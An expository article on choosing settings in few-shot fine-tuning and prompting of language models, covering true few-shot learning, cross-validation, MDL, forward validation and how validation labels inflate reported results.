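Someone who fine-tunes a model on 32 examples has to choose a learning rate, a number of training steps and a template. People usually try several settings and keep whichever does best on a validation set. Setting examples aside for validation has little effect on training when there are thousands of them, but with 32, each one set aside is one fewer to train on. A much larger validation set would defeat the purpose of learning from few examples, because the user could train on it instead.

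### Labels left out of the count

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that many few-shot results relied on labels that researchers did not count. In tuned few-shot learning, as they call it, researchers train on a few examples but choose settings on a large validation set. In true few-shot learning, they use the same few examples for both. Brown and colleagues, for example, used validation data to try different wordings and numbers of demonstrations for GPT-3. Validation data were also used to choose the template and stopping point for ADAPET, an improved version of PET. Perez and colleagues argue that a fair comparison for a tuned method is ordinary fine-tuning on the training and validation labels together.

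"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested two standard ways of choosing settings from the few examples alone. Cross-validation divides the examples into equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Minimum description length (MDL) takes the parts in order and tests on each one after training on those before it, so it favours settings that help the model learn from fewer examples. The name comes from data compression, because a model that predicts the labels well could be used to store them in fewer bits.

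In the first experiment, on prompting, nine GPT models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters completed facts such as "The birthplace of Dante was ___" after five demonstrations. Perez and colleagues had an average of about 12 wordings for each of 41 kinds of fact, and averaged the results over all 120 orders of the demonstrations. The wordings that cross-validation and MDL chose were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For most model sizes, cross-validation's choice beat a random wording only about 56% of the time. Neither increasing the labelled examples from five to 40 nor using more computation brought consistent improvement.

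In the second experiment, on fine-tuning, Perez and colleagues trained ADAPET on 32 examples from each SuperGLUE task, trying 16 combinations of stopping point and share of words masked in training.

| How the setting was chosen | Average SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| Best of the 16, using validation labels | 77.2 |
| Average of all 16 | 73.9 |
| MDL on the 32 examples | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |
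| Worst of the 16 | 69.4 |

Choosing settings with the 32 examples did no better than choosing at random, and about 4 points worse than choosing with validation labels. ADAPET's reported score was 77.3, compared with 74.1 for PET and 73.2 for GPT-3 on the same data. Without the validation labels, ADAPET falls below PET and is about level with GPT-3.

The 4-point gap is probably somewhat too large, because the best setting was picked and scored on the same validation examples, so its score includes some luck. The comparison with the average setting does not have this problem. In a preliminary test on WiC, cross-validation needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 examples to choose better-than-average settings. On BoolQ, even 9,000 were not enough, possibly because retraining with the chosen setting adds random variation.

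### Why 32 examples are too few to choose by

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% and the validation set has 32 examples. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 32) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points. Now suppose that a user tries nine settings, all equally good. If their errors are independent, the best of the nine scores will lie about 1.5 standard errors above the true value on average. The winner will therefore seem to be about 90% accurate, an overstatement of about 10 points.

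In practice the errors are not independent, because all nine models answer the same 32 questions and tend to miss the same hard ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the overstatement shrinks to about 7 points. But nine is a low count. Gao and colleagues tried three learning rates with three batch sizes (the number of examples per training step) and chose among ten snapshots of each run, which makes 90 candidates.

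An inflated validation score does no harm if the settings are equally good and the final test uses other data. If the settings differ, though, a small validation set can lead to choosing the worse one. When one setting is 80% accurate and another 75%, and their errors are independent, the worse one will score higher on 32 validation examples about a third of the time. Reducing the standard error of the better setting's measured accuracy to 2 points would take 400 examples.

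### Keeping the choice within the budget

Gao and colleagues measured how much performance drops when the validation set is only as large as the training set. The table shows their results for RoBERTa-large with 16 training examples per class and either no validation set, one the same size as the training set, or one ten times larger. With no validation set, they used fixed settings from Schick and Schütze. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for MRPC, which is scored by F1.

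| Task | Method | No validation set | Equal size | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | New head | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| SST-2 | Template | 92.1 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| SNLI | New head | 49.2 | 48.4 | 52.0 |
| SNLI | Template | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.7 |
| TREC | New head | 83.9 | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| TREC | Template | 84.8 | 84.8 | 89.3 |
| MRPC | New head | 77.8 | 76.6 | 79.6 |
| MRPC | Template | 70.2 | 74.5 | 80.9 |

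On SST-2 and SNLI the template leads by at least 9 points in every column. On MRPC the new head leads by 7.6 points with no validation set but trails by 1.3 points with the largest one, so a researcher could find either method better depending on the number of validation labels. A validation set as large as the training set usually helps a little, but it doubles the number of labels, and the comparison doesn't include training on the extra examples as well.

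Kirstain and colleagues counted validation examples as part of the labeled data, using 75% of the examples for training and 25% for validation, and tried eight settings for each case. With 32 examples, this leaves 24 for training and 8 for validation, so one validation answer changes the score by 12.5 points, and the standard error at 80% accuracy is 14 points. With 2,048 examples, the validation set has 512 and the standard error is below 2 points. This way of choosing settings is therefore sound for the larger sizes but close to random for the smallest.

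Repeating the split makes better use of the same labels. *FewNLU* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2021) compared several ways of dividing 64 labelled examples, using PET with DeBERTa on seven SuperGLUE tasks. Its own method, Multi-Splits, randomly divides the examples into 32 for training and 32 for validation, does this four times, and averages each setting's validation scores. The correlation below measures how closely the ranking of settings by validation score matched their ranking by test score, where 1 is a perfect match.

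| Method | Examples for training / validation in each run | Rank correlation | Test score of the chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | 32 / 32 | 0.72 | 79.0 |
| Cross-validation | 48 / 16 | 0.44 | 78.7 |
| MDL | 32–56 / 8 | 0.37 | 77.0 |

Multi-Splits ranks settings much more reliably than cross-validation, but the setting it chooses is only 0.3 points better. It also can't correct for an unrepresentative set of 64 examples, since every split comes from those same examples.

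### One recipe fixed in advance

A user can avoid the choice by applying the same settings to every task. Perez and colleagues were sceptical of such fixed settings because it was unclear how their designers had chosen them without looking at validation scores. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) responded by studying how much PET's settings matter. They trained RoBERTa-base on 10 or 100 examples from three classification tasks, with 23 handwritten templates for each task.

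PET consistently beat even the best individual template. Four templates performed nearly as well as all 23. Accuracy hardly changed when Schick and Schütze added templates made of random words, even when these outnumbered the good ones. The number of training steps and the batch size made little difference. The learning rate mattered most, but 0.00001 and 0.00005, the values typical of earlier work, gave the best results on all three tasks.

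They also used two checks that need no extra labels. They restarted a run with a new seed if the model got fewer than half of its training examples right, or if it gave every input the same answer.

The RAFT benchmark has no validation set. Schick and Schütze fixed most of PET's settings beforehand, and PET beat GPT-3 by about 7 points and came close to the human annotators on 7 of the 11 tasks. On a task with 77 classes, their first check showed that the final classifier had not fitted its training data, so they trained it for longer. However, PET could also train on the unlabelled test texts, which RAFT's rules allow. Liu and colleagues likewise used one T-Few recipe for all of RAFT, with a small change to the input format for the 77-class task.

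Schick and Schütze acknowledge that a user who follows a fixed recipe doesn't learn how accurate the model is on their task. Measuring accuracy requires labelled examples that the model has not trained on.

### Forward validation

Bornschein and colleagues get both a choice of settings and some indication of accuracy without setting any examples aside. In forward validation, also called prequential evaluation, each example serves first as a test question and then as training data. For their combined method, which trains on inputs containing demonstrations, it works as follows:

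1. Put the labelled examples in random order and start from the pretrained model.
2. Take the next example. Have the model predict its answer, with some of the earlier examples as demonstrations, and record how good the prediction was.
3. Train the model on that example for a fixed number of gradient steps, drawing new demonstrations from the earlier examples each time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no examples are left, then average the recorded scores.
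5. Do the same for every setting, and keep the model from the run with the best average.

For plain fine-tuning, the program leaves out the demonstrations. The chain rule of probability justifies forward validation. The log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of each item given those before it, so a setting that predicts each new example well assigns a high probability to the data as a whole. MDL uses the same principle, but Perez and colleagues trained a separate ADAPET model for each part of the data, whereas forward validation continues a single run.

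Forward validation saves computation as well as labels. Bornschein and colleagues tried 15 settings, combining three learning rates with five training lengths. Forward validation needs 15 runs, each of which ends with a model trained on all the examples. Eight-fold cross-validation would need 120 runs, plus one more to train the final model.

They compared forward validation with the single setting that did best on average over all 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. This comparison favored the single setting, because they picked it using the test scores. For plain fine-tuning, choosing a setting for each task by forward validation still did better, by 2 to 3 points with 30 examples and by 4 to 10 points with 150. For the combined method, it made no difference with 30 examples and gained 1 to 3 points with 150. Given a margin of error of about 2 points, the choice of settings seems to matter little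 at 30 examples and a good deal at 150, at least for plain fine-tuning.

The forward score tends to underestimate the final model's accuracy because it includes the first few predictions, when the model has hardly been trained. It can also favour a setting that learns fast over one that ends up more accurate. Thirty examples still give only 30 predictions, so the sampling error calculated above applies here too.

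### How to sample and what to report

The choice of training examples affects a comparison as much as the choice of settings does. In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) used simulations to estimate how many random draws of training examples a benchmark needs. With 60 or fewer draws, the 95% confidence intervals could miss the true accuracy noticeably more than 5% of the time. They settled on 90 draws, each with about 470 test examples, as a compromise between precision and cost. Brown and colleagues had used one draw, and Gao and colleagues had used five.

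Their benchmark provides neither validation nor unlabelled data for the test tasks. Each class has one to five training examples, and classes can be unequal in size, as they often are in practice. They recommend testing all methods on the same draws of training examples and publishing the result of each draw with confidence intervals and standard deviations. An unlucky draw usually hurts every method, so the difference between two methods on the same draw varies less than either score. Perez and colleagues also recommend that researchers list every setting they tried, count all validation labels, and run the final test once. They advise against reusing settings that someone else tuned on the same benchmark.

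Large validation sets were still common in 2026, at least in work on images. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) criticises tuning on them and recommends choosing settings from the training examples alone. *LAMP* (2026) measures how validation set size affects a method that adapts image classifiers using four training images per class. On a dataset of satellite images, the method beat its baseline by 5 to 7 points when its settings were chosen with 540 validation images per class. With one validation image per class, the selection procedure fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 cases.

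### Which fine-tuning results hold up

Zheng and colleagues re-tested the main template-based methods with Multi-Splits, training on 32 examples at a time. The table gives average scores over the seven tasks.

| Method | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 53.7 | 60.1 |
| PET | 70.7 | 79.0 |
| ADAPET | 74.4 | 79.0 |
| P-tuning (trains part of the template) | 71.8 | 79.5 |

Templates still beat a new head by at least 17 points with both models, but the ranking of the template methods depends on the model, since ADAPET's lead over PET disappears with DeBERTa. Some scores also fell well below the published ones, with PET's accuracy on COPA dropping from 95.0% to 81.8% and P-tuning's on RTE from 76.5% to 63.3%. The choice of settings may not explain all of PET's drop, because the original score came from several models combined. However, PET's score on RTE rose by 3 points.

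ALBERT's narrow win over GPT-3 on SuperGLUE is weak evidence by itself that a small fine-tuned model can match GPT-3 at classification, since both sides could have benefited from looking at validation data. RAFT also supports that claim. Two other findings remain credible because of how the fine-tuning settings were chosen. Kirstain and colleagues found that T5 overtakes GPT-3 on some tasks after a few hundred examples, and they chose T5's settings from those same examples. Bornschein and colleagues found that fine-tuning overtakes prompting by 150 examples, and they chose the fine-tuning settings by forward validation.

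Fine-tuning's apparent lead in the 30-billion-parameter OPT model disappeared once the snapshot was chosen without the test data. The break-even points that Iqbal and colleagues measured against the commercial model Jev understate how many labels a user has to collect, because they leave out the labels used to choose the settings.
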